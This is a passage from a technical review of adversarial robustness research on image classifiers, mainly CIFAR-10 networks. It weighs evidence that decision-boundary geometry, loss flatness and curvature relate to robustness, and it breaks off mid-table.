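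The search keeps pixel values within their limits throughout. Some earlier methods enforced the limits only afterwards, by clipping values that were too high or too low, which rotates the vectors. In a check on 100 handwritten digits, one such method produced no exactly perpendicular pairs, so its count of separate directions is unreliable.

The CIFAR-10 measurements cover a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16. One copy of each had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with an L2 bound of 0.5. The 100 test images include ten from each class, and the networks classify all of them correctly. For the two ResNet-50s, the published accuracies imply the following numbers of images, out of 100, whose boundary is further away than a given L2 distance:

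| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the ordinary network, the first ten directions all reached the boundary within an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual attack bound, for every image. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away. In both networks, the distance grew fastest over the first few directions. The changes to the image became visible to a person at around the 20th direction in the adversarially trained network, but were still hard to see at the 50th in the ordinary one.

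The search found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to save computation, so the boundary has to bend or fold around the image. If the boundary were one flat surface, an exact search would find only one direction, because everything perpendicular to the shortest route runs parallel to the surface. Flat boundaries with each of the nine rival classes would allow at most nine directions.

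The directions also lead to several different classes. Adversarial training made the mix of nearby classes more even for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50 and six of the ten in the WideResNet.

### Between the directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of the 50 directions to check whether the short routes were separate narrow spikes. The distance usually changed smoothly from one direction to the next, although in some cases the boundary was much further away in between. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, contrary to an early hypothesis that they are isolated points.

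The averages probably understate the distance to the boundary along mixtures of directions, because Paiton and colleagues discarded any mixture whose boundary point had invalid pixel values, and distant points are more likely to have them. As few as 40% of the mixtures remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Random sampling error is a much smaller concern. Repeating the sampling ten times for one image gave an average distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

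A network can have a nearby boundary in 50 directions and still rarely be fooled by random noise. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the part of a random change that lies within any given set of 50 directions is only about 13% as long as the whole change. If only that part mattered, the noise would have to be about eight times longer than a change confined to those directions to have the same effect.

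### Curvature near the images

The curvature measurements, at 50 of the images, come from the ELU versions of the ResNet-50 and not from the networks in the table.

Every boundary point examined bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The bending was stronger within the adversarial directions than within random ones, as one would expect if only a few directions are strongly curved. Suppose ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 5 and the rest are zero. The average curvature along a random direction is then 0.016, so the boundary would look almost flat in a random sample of directions.

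The boundary was also more curved between a test image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training straightened it in both places, and the effect was larger within the adversarial directions than within random ones.

Near images, the ordinary network's boundary had negative average curvature, which in Paiton and colleagues' convention means that it bends away from the image. If it kept bending away, it would never meet the perpendicular directions, yet all 50 of them reach a boundary. Curvature describes a surface only close to a point, so the boundary must turn back farther out, or the perpendicular directions must reach other parts of it. The curvature at the nearest boundary point is therefore a poor guide to how many other directions an attacker could use.

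### Training method, architecture and accuracy

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy does. The two ordinarily trained networks had nearly the same boundary distances despite their different sizes. The adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest, but this difference was small compared with the difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

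The evidence for this is limited. It comes from a comparison of two training methods on two designs from the same family, with one training run for each combination. The curvature check on the WideResNet used only ten images and eight directions. Five training runs on handwritten digits gave similar results, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of those images.

Paiton and colleagues also report that more curved boundaries are associated with greater vulnerability, based mainly on a comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training changes both a boundary's curvature and its distance from the inputs, so the comparison can't show whether straightening a boundary would help if its distance stayed the same. The curvature results apply only to networks with smooth activation functions, while many image classifiers use ReLU.

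### Earlier evidence that only a few directions are curved

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. The boundary was mostly flat, with most curvatures close to zero and a few strongly positive or negative.

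They then asked whether different images share the curved directions. They used 100 training images to extract the directions in which the boundary was most often strongly curved. In LeNet, the boundary was also unusually curved in these directions near images not used to find them. The strongest directions looked like small, localized edge patterns.

Noise confined to the top 200 shared directions fooled the network far more easily than noise perpendicular to them. Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much of various changes lay within those 200 directions:

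| Type of change | Share of its length, LeNet | Share of its length, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The networks were thus sensitive to changes in directions along which natural images barely differ. This fits the argument that training data do little to constrain networks in such directions, though LeNet and NiN are tiny by current standards and the experiment did not include adversarial training.

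Paiton and colleagues criticize the curvature formulas in several earlier papers. They tested two of the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius. One formula had an average error of 0.1 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1. This formula produces an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, and one extra zero among ten values would cause exactly this error. It would have little effect on an average over 3,072 values.

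The other formula, which does not scale the gradient to length 1, had an error of about 150 on the same sphere. Fawzi and colleagues print this formula, but they describe part of it as a projection, which is true only if the gradient is scaled. If their code scaled the gradient, their finding that the boundaries are mostly flat still holds.

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) and Paiton and colleagues (2026) both report a bias towards negative curvature, but they print their formulas with opposite signs, so their findings may not agree. Taken literally, "negative" means a boundary that wraps around the image in the 2017 paper and one that bends away from it in the 2026 paper.

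### More complex but less curved

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022), Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones argued that robust networks have more complex boundaries, even if adversarial training straightens them. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary, and their argument starts from the data instead of a network.

Except in special arrangements of the points, one flat surface can separate a CIFAR-10 image from its 3,072 nearest neighbours in another class. Moving the image to the closest weighted average of the neighbours makes this impossible, because any flat surface with all the neighbours on one side has their weighted averages on that side too. A classifier that labels the neighbours correctly and still gives the moved image its original label therefore needs a boundary with more than one flat piece.

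Over all CIFAR-10 training images, the shortest such move has an L2 length of 0.578, less than a quarter of the smallest distance between two images of different classes (2.751). This length is just above the usual L2 bound of 0.5, and an L-infinity attack can exceed it by changing only 340 of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255.

Kienitz and colleagues identified 132 moved images that lie unusually close to their originals. They tested thirteen published robust models, and copies retrained without robust methods, on these images. In the four pairs they report in the main text, the robust models kept the original label for 79% to 94% of the moved images, while the copies did so for 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust training produces more complex boundaries.

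This is indirect evidence, because nobody counted the flat pieces. The 132 cases are a tiny fraction of the possible pairings of a training image with another class. Most of the moved images are blurs without a recognizable object, so keeping the original label isn't clearly correct. Kienitz and colleagues warn that training on changes of this size can amount to training on wrong labels.

Complexity and curvature are different quantities, so the two findings need not conflict. A circle of radius 1 has curvature 1, and a circle of radius 10 has curvature 0.1. An inscribed polygon that stays within 0.01 of the circle needs 23 sides for the small circle and 71 for the large one, even though the large one is less curved. Similarly, a robust network's boundary could turn gently everywhere and still need many pieces because it has to go around more images.

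Paiton and colleagues examined the boundary mostly where it comes closest to a test image, while Kienitz and colleagues examined points between an image and another class. The training bound of 0.5 in the newer work is also below 0.578, the value at which the argument of Kienitz and colleagues begins to require extra pieces. Settling the matter would require measuring both quantities on the same networks.

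### The size of the regions beyond the boundary

A boundary that is close in many directions suggests that each class occupies a large part of the input space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% probability. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is that confident, then compute the participation ratio of the resulting images, which measures how evenly the images spread over different directions.

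The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower participation ratios had higher robust accuracy, and in those networks images lay further from the regions of other classes. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios far above those of real images.

The "dimension" here is a measure of spread. If a network's probabilities change continuously, any nonempty set defined by a probability above 90% has the full 3,072 dimensions. The result may also depend on the starting noise, which is spread almost evenly. Small adjustments are enough to make an ordinary network confident, so its samples stay close to that noise. A robust network probably requires larger adjustments, which may be why its participation ratio is lower.

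Differences in confidence could also distort the comparison. Robust networks typically assign the correct CIFAR-10 class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the 90% threshold excludes most real images for them but not for ordinary networks.

Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simple model in which each region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low values to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The model explains why high-dimensional regions are closer, but even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, while almost every image in the ordinary ResNet-50 has a boundary within 0.25. Something else must explain why the boundaries are that close.

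### Sharpness along the path of an attack

Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness in the last layer of a ResNet-18 at each step of a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak, then fell almost to zero. The loss kept rising well after sharpness peaked and reached the tens. A loss of 20 means the model gives the correct class a probability of about two in a billion.

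The peak marks the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues call the flat region beyond it, where the model is confidently wrong, the "uncanny valley".

*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how general the pattern is. On CIFAR-10, average sharpness peaked around the third step in all four architectures tested. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the unaltered images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in very flat ones. The pattern was weaker in three language models under attacks that add text to a prompt. In one of them, Llama 2, average sharpness stayed comparatively high throughout.

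Adversarial training delays the fall in sharpness during an attack. The 2024 experiments trained WideResNets with perturbation bounds from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with a bound of 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in networks trained with small bounds than in an ordinary network, and it stayed high until the attack ended in networks trained with bounds above 5/255. A longer attack with a bound of 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks as well.

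In a WideResNet, the four layers before the last one showed the same rise and fall on a sample of 500 images.

### Why a flat point can be a wrong answer

Flatness at an input cannot show that the prediction there is right, because the closed form for relative sharpness does not contain the correct label. What differs between a right and a wrong answer is the slope of the loss. In a model with two classes, the curvature and slope with respect to the score difference are:

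| Probability of the correct class | Curvature | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The "valley" is therefore flat only in the sense that the loss has no curvature there. Measured against the correct label, its slope is steep. Walter and colleagues describe the gradients in this region as nearly vanishing, but under cross-entropy the slope with respect to the scores is close to its maximum.

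The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian do not depend on the slope of the loss. An average over random weight changes also largely misses the slope, because increases and decreases in the loss cancel. A worst-case measure would detect it, because the worst weight change follows the slope upward. But computing the slope requires the correct label, and anyone who has the label can check the prediction directly.

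Extreme flatness can still be a sign that an image is adversarial. In a preliminary test by Walter and colleagues, a simple threshold on relative sharpness separated unaltered CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. The test did not include attackers who know about the threshold and could stop the attack earlier, where the sharpness matches that of an ordinary image.

Sharpness at the unaltered image gives some information about the loss nearby. Under a very weak attack, with an L2 bound of 0.025, the loss stayed nearly constant at first, then rose abruptly. On CIFAR-10, images with lower initial sharpness tended to have a wider zone of nearly constant loss. The relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. These zones were still too narrow to prevent the label from changing.

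Comparing networks gives less support for flatness as a measure of robustness. Walter and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an attack bound 20 times larger, and found that its stable zones were wider by roughly the same factor. Yet this far more robust network was slightly sharper than the ordinary one, with a Hessian trace of about 1.0 against 0.6. They attribute this to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

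## Experiments that change one measure and observe robustness

Adversarial training changes a network's flatness, boundary, confidence and accuracy at once, so comparing it with ordinary training cannot show which of these changes makes the network harder to fool. A better test is to change one measure and see whether robust accuracy also changes. Only the first experiment below changes a measure while keeping the decision boundary fixed. The others use new training methods, which always alter more than the measure they target.

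### Rescaling the last layer

The cleanest way to change flatness requires no training. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. Larger factors generally flatten the loss without moving the decision boundary. The team then attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 25 steps of PGD under an L2 bound of 0.025, a twentieth of the usual bound. The original network classified 90.33% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 93% without an attack. They also measured the loss of each scaled network along the attack paths.

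For most images, the loss rose less as the factor s increased, with almost no rise at the largest factors. In one example, the loss climbed steadily from the first step at s = 0.5, but at s = 50 it stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the zone of nearly constant loss a basin. Basins widened as s grew, and the same pattern appeared in three other architectures, on CIFAR-100, and in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

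A two-class model shows why this says little about labels. If m is the original score difference in favour of the correct class, the scaled network's loss is log(1 + e^(−sm)). Suppose an attack lowers m from 8 to 4, which leaves the label unchanged, or from 8 to −1, which changes it:

| Factor s | Rise in loss, label unchanged | Rise in loss, label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 1.3 |
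| 50 | almost 0 | 50 |

A large scaling factor s stabilizes the loss for images that keep their label and destabilizes it for those that lose it. The weak attack changed the label of only about 3% of the images, so the results mostly reflect images that kept theirs. Flattening by this method can widen a basin only as far as the decision boundary, which scaling does not move, because the loss there is at least 0.69 for any s.

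A second test used a standard ten-step PGD attack with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100, as high as on unaltered images. But the adversarial examples found at s = 1 also fooled every scaled network. The attack on the scaled networks failed only because its gradient vanished (gradient masking). Anyone who validated relative sharpness against PGD on these networks would conclude that relative sharpness predicts robustness very well, even though the networks are all equally easy to fool.

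Lowering the Hessian trace or relative sharpness therefore does not in itself make a network more robust, and neither do the higher confidence and thinner boundary that come with scaling. Flattening could affect robustness only if it also moved the decision boundary.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Training for flatness can move the boundary. The best-known method is adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. It adds a worst-case weight change ν to adversarial training:

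$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\nu^{(l)}\|\le\gamma\|w^{(l)}\|}\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x_i',\,w+\nu),\,y_i)$$

In each layer, the size of ν is limited to a fraction γ of the size of the weights, as in the flatness measure of Stutz and colleagues. At each step, the method attacks a batch of images with PGD and moves the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the loss on that batch. It computes the training gradient at the moved weights and applies the update to the original weights. This adds about 8% to the training time.

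Wu and colleagues combined the method with five existing defences and tested the results with AutoAttack, using CIFAR-10, large networks and the 8/255 bound:

| Existing defence | Robust accuracy without it | Robust accuracy with it | Change in accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | −0.50 points |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | +0.71 |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | +0.26 |
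| Adversarial training after pre-training on other data | 54.92% | 57.39% | +0.44 |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% | −1.44 |

The gains are modest, from 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but they hold under a strong attack, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain them.

Much of the benefit of weight perturbation comes from preventing robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a smaller adversarially trained network reached 27.22% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best point in training but fell to 20.82% by the end. With weight perturbation, the figures were 30.71% and 30.28%, a gain of 3.5 points at the best point and 9.5 points at the end.

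Varying γ comes close to a dose-response test. As γ rose, the adversarial loss became flatter and the robust generalization gap shrank, but robust accuracy on test images peaked at a moderate γ and then fell. The flattest network, at γ = 0.02, had the smallest gap, but its robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. Early stopping similarly produced the flattest loss of the five training methods that Wu and colleagues compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network's robust accuracy on its training images had reached only about 60%.

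They also tried random weight changes instead of worst-case ones. Random changes flattened the loss only when they were very large. With random changes as large as the weights, the network became about as flat as one trained with worst-case changes of 0.5%, but its robust accuracy fell because such large changes made training difficult. Two networks can therefore be equally flat in this sense but differ in robustness.

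These experiments support the claim that flattening the adversarial loss narrows the robust generalization gap. Flattening improves robust accuracy only while the network can still fit its training images under attack. The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of flatness on the gap, because the method computes its training gradient at shifted weights and produced smaller weights in the deeper layers, so it may reduce overfitting in ways that flatness does not capture.

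### Sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial examples

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, makes the same kind of weight change during ordinary training, with unaltered images only. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, which it approximates with one gradient step. Its inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested whether it also helps against attacks. They used a small ResNet and ran AutoAttack with an L2 bound of 32/255, or about 0.125:

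| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.5% | 58.4% | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, L2 bound 0.5 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

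SAM improved robust accuracy by up to 27 points on CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The figure for ρ = 0.3 is uncertain because the paper gives it as both 47.8% and 57.8%. The paper's opening example makes SAM look slightly better by comparing it with Adam, another common optimizer, which scored only 3.4% under attack on CIFAR-100, instead of plain SGD, which is the stronger baseline.

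The gain probably came from SAM moving the boundary away from the images, not from gradient masking like that in the rescaling experiment. If SAM had only weakened the gradients, PGD would overestimate robustness more for SAM than for SGD. Instead, PGD's figure was 9.8 points above AutoAttack's for the SGD network and 6.8 points above it for SAM with ρ = 0.4.

SAM improved robustness only modestly. The L2 attack bound was a quarter of the usual one, and the L-infinity tests used 1/255 instead of 8/255. Adversarial training with an even smaller L2 bound, 16/255, gave 57.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the same AutoAttack test, almost twice SAM's best result, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points relative to SGD. SAM's advantage also varied by network, from 11.9 points on the small ResNet to 2.9 on a vision transformer and 2.4 on a WideResNet.

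Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with a toy linear classifier. Its inputs are one reliable feature that small changes cannot flip and many weak features that average η for one class and −η for the other. Because η is small, an attacker can easily reverse the weak features. Adversarial training with an attack bound ε < η multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small weight change of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.2, an attack bound of 0.1 doubles the relative weight, while a SAM weight change of 0.3 raises it by only 6%. The model thus correctly predicts the direction of SAM's effect, and predicts a much weaker effect than that of adversarial training.

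If this explanation carries over to deep networks, SAM helps by changing which features the network relies on. The results relate robustness to ρ, a setting of the training method, so they don't show that the flattest networks were the most robust. Adaptive SAM, a variant designed to withstand rescaling of the weights, reached only 44.2% on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.5. But ρ has different units in the two methods, so this comparison doesn't fairly test whether correcting for scale removes the benefit.

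Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment on text instead of images, training a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training with SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered reviews.

### Data augmentation and flat minima

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, can also flatten the loss. Yoo and Yoon trained the same WideResNet with five augmentation methods and without any, and measured flatness in three ways. One is the PAC-Bayes measure 1/σ. Another is the average loss under random weight changes, and the last is a version of worst-case sharpness. Lower values mean flatter for all three. Their CIFAR-10 results, converted here from error rates to accuracies, include 20-step PGD with an L2 bound of 0.5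 and seven-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 8/255:

| Augmentation | PAC-Bayes 1/σ | Average loss nearby | Worst-case sharpness | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, L2 attack | Accuracy, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 90.3% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 95.6% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.3 | 95.8% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
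| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 95.8% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepAugment | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 80.9% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| StyleAug | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.8 | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix flattened the loss by every measure and improved accuracy under the L2 attack by 1 to 12 points. None of the five methods improved accuracy under the L-infinity attack. Both are PGD attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack, so the measured accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy.

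How well flatness tracks robustness here depends on how flatness is measured. For the L2 attack, Kendall's tau between flatness and robust accuracy is 0.73 for average nearby loss, 0.60 for worst-case sharpness and 0.20 for PAC-Bayes. Six networks are too few for firm conclusions, but the measures disagree widely about DeepAugment, which gave by far the flattest network by the PAC-Bayes measure but a sharper one than no augmentation by worst-case sharpness. Average nearby loss may do best partly because it does not subtract the loss at the trained weights, so a low loss there also makes a network count as flatter.

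Other results in the same work count against a simple causal link between flatness and robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, AugMix and PixMix again made networks flatter by all three measures, but accuracy under an L2 attack fell by 3.2 and 5.7 points, respectively. When Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network became flatter by every measure. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 37.1% under the L2 attack but fell from 5.5% to 1.6% under the L-infinity attack. The baseline was very weak because it was trained with a one-step attack. A standard adversarially trained network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack at the same L-infinity bound.

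Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation helps when it produces some images very close to the originals, as AugMix does and StyleAug does not. They attribute the benefit to flat minima. But training on nearby images also directly teaches the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image, which could both improve robustness and flatten the loss. Augmentation also changes accuracy on unaltered images, and in this experiment lowered it by as much as nine points. The experiment can't separate these effects from that of flatness.

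### Penalizing curvature in the inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels. To test whether this reduction causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks for low curvature without using adversarial examples.

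Their theory approximates the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and c the rise in loss that would change the label. The smallest successful change then has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

When ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this minimum is close to 1 for a curvature near zero, 0.5 for a curvature of 4, and 0.36 for a curvature of 10. Lower curvature keeps the loss from accelerating as the attacker moves away from the image.

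Penalizing the full Hessian would take too much computation, so the method penalizes the change in the gradient over a short step:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

Here h is the step length and z is the direction given by the signs of the gradient's components. Attacks tend to follow this direction, and the loss curves strongly along it. The method needs two gradient computations per training step, compared with about ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way and applied the method for 20 passes through the data.

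On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a WideResNet. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. A 100-step attack reduced the WideResNet's accuracy to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use gradients was less successful.

The gains mostly held up in later tests. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the two networks, robust accuracy fell by less than three points each, to 33.70% and 38.50%. A standard adversarially trained network in the same comparison lost three points and ended at 44.04%, while many other defences from those years lost more than twenty points. Curvature regularization therefore produces real robustness, though less than adversarial training does.

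This is stronger causal evidence than any of the flatness experiments provide, because the penalty raised robust accuracy from zero without training on attacked images. But the penalty changed more than curvature. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 95% to 81% for the ResNet-18 and to 83% for the WideResNet. The boundary also moved away from the images, as it must if fewer attacks succeed. The regularized ResNet-18 had a curvature profile very similar to that of an adversarially trained one, yet adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy. Something besides curvature therefore probably contributes, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned settings could also explain the difference.

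The penalty applies to the curvature of the loss, not of the decision boundary. Cross-sections of the boundary looked flatter after adversarial training, but no experiment here flattened the boundary while keeping its distance from the image fixed. The result therefore supports the view that a smoother loss around the image is a cause of robustness, but whether boundary curvature also matters remains unknown.

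Two later proposals reduce curvature by other means. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) changes the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Activation functions with low curvature largely prevented robust overfitting, which standard regularization had failed to do. This resembles the main benefit of adversarial weight perturbation, but it comes from changing the network's design, and the network still needs adversarial training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses limits for each layer to compute an upper limit on the whole network's curvature, then adds that limit to the training objective as a penalty. The same limit also gives a certified radius for each image, which gradient masking cannot inflate.

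### Thickening the boundary

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat is labeled 70% dog and 30% cat, so the network learns to pass gradually from one class to the other. Yang and colleagues prove that minimizing the mixup loss gives a network the thickest possible boundary in a worst-case sense. They also propose noisy mixup, which aims to thicken the boundary between unaltered images and arbitrarily transformed ones too. It produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

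Thickening a boundary and observing more robustness is not enough to establish that thickness causes robustness. Lowering a network's confidence thickens its boundary without moving it, and mixup's blended labels discourage extreme confidence. Mixup also adds new kinds of training images, and any gain in robustness could come from those images or from a more distant boundary. To isolate thickness, researchers would have to compare networks whose scores have the same overall scale and whose boundaries are equally far from the images.

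Wu and colleagues added ordinary mixup to adversarial training and found that it did no better than stopping adversarial training early. Weight perturbation did better, raising the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. They did not measure boundary thickness, so the comparison shows only that mixup, which is expected to thicken the boundary, need not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

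### Lowering effective dimension

The evidence for effective dimension is that adversarial training lowers it, as Khachaturov and Mullins observed. But adversarial training also changes many other things about a network, so this result can't show that a lower effective dimension makes the network more robust.

The rescaling experiment bears on effective dimension, although Walter and colleagues did not compute it. Effective dimension can never exceed the Hessian's trace divided by z. Between s = 1 and s = 100, the squared size of the last layer's weights grew 10,000-fold, while relative sharpness, which is that squared size times the trace, fell. The trace of the last layer's Hessian must therefore have shrunk by a factor of more than 10,000. For any fixed z, the upper limit on the layer's effective dimension fell by the same factor, but the same adversarial examples still fooled the network.

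Lowering effective dimension only by raising confidence thus gives no protection, but lowering it by making the network depend on fewer weight directions might. Training with SAM would not necessarily test this, because flattening a few very steep directions barely changes the effective dimension. A direct test would penalize the sum of λ/(λ + z) during training, hold the scale of the scores fixed, and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

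## Correlations across many trained models

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from comparing networks instead of altering them. Researchers train or download many networks, compute a measure for each one, and check whether the measure ranks them in the same order as their robustness does. This tests whether the measure works as a proxy for robustness, but it can't show what causes robustness. The three main comparisons reach conclusions that seem hard to reconcile, partly because they use different targets, networks and formulas.

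### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with plain adversarial training and many variants, including TRADES, MART, adversarial weight perturbation, extra unlabelled images, label noise and different activation functions. They started from a ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs, by default without early stopping. For each network, they measured the average-case and worst-case sharpness of the adversarial loss. They compared both with the adversarial loss on 1,000 test images, using 20-step PGD from ten random starting points.

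Flatter networks had much lower adversarial loss. Adversarial loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was not correlated with robustness. The average-case relationship also held among networks trained by the same method with different settings, such as weight decay strength.

Sharpness and adversarial loss also moved together during training. In plain adversarial training, robust overfitting began shortly after the learning rate dropped at pass 60. From then on, both kinds of sharpness rose along with the adversarial loss on test images. Stopping early therefore gives a flatter and more robust network.

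However, a lower adversarial loss does not always mean higher robust accuracy. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, but the adversarial loss of the plain network rose to around 4 because it was confidently wrong. If the probability of the correct class on an attacked image rises from 2% to 5%, the loss falls from 3.9 to 3.0, yet the image is still misclassified. Some of the networks in the study illustrate the difference (robust accuracy is under AutoAttack):

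| Training | Average-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Test images, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| SiLU activation function | 1.71 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
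| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |

Adding label smoothing to plain adversarial training nearly halved sharpness but raised robust accuracy on test images by only 1.6 points. The SiLU network was sharper than the plain adversarially trained network, yet its robust accuracy was 2.8 points higher.

Early stopping removes most of the differences in robust accuracy between networks. Of the 19 networks Stutz and colleagues list, the seven most robust at the end of training had an average sharpness of 0.40 and an average robust accuracy of 45.7%, while the seven least robust averaged 1.21 and 39.0%. With early stopping, the same two groups had average robust accuracies of 46.4% and 45.6%. Sharpness at the end of training therefore mainly indicates how badly a network has overfitted, and much less how robust the same training method would be with early stopping.

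### Comparing 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues tested whether such relationships hold across the training choices people make in practice. They varied eight settings: the architecture, the training method, the number of attack steps during training (one or ten), adversarial weight perturbation, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. This gave 1,344 networks, a seventh of them with ordinary training. They computed every measure on the whole training set, and their main target was the robust generalization gap.

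The table gives Kendall's tau for boundary thickness, five measures of sharpness and the training adversarial loss. For all the sharpness measures, higher values mean greater sharpness. The "similar loss" column gives the average tau within groups of networks whose training adversarial losses lie within 0.1 of each other.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, training adversarial loss at most 1.5 | Gap, similar loss | Robust accuracy, all networks |
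|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
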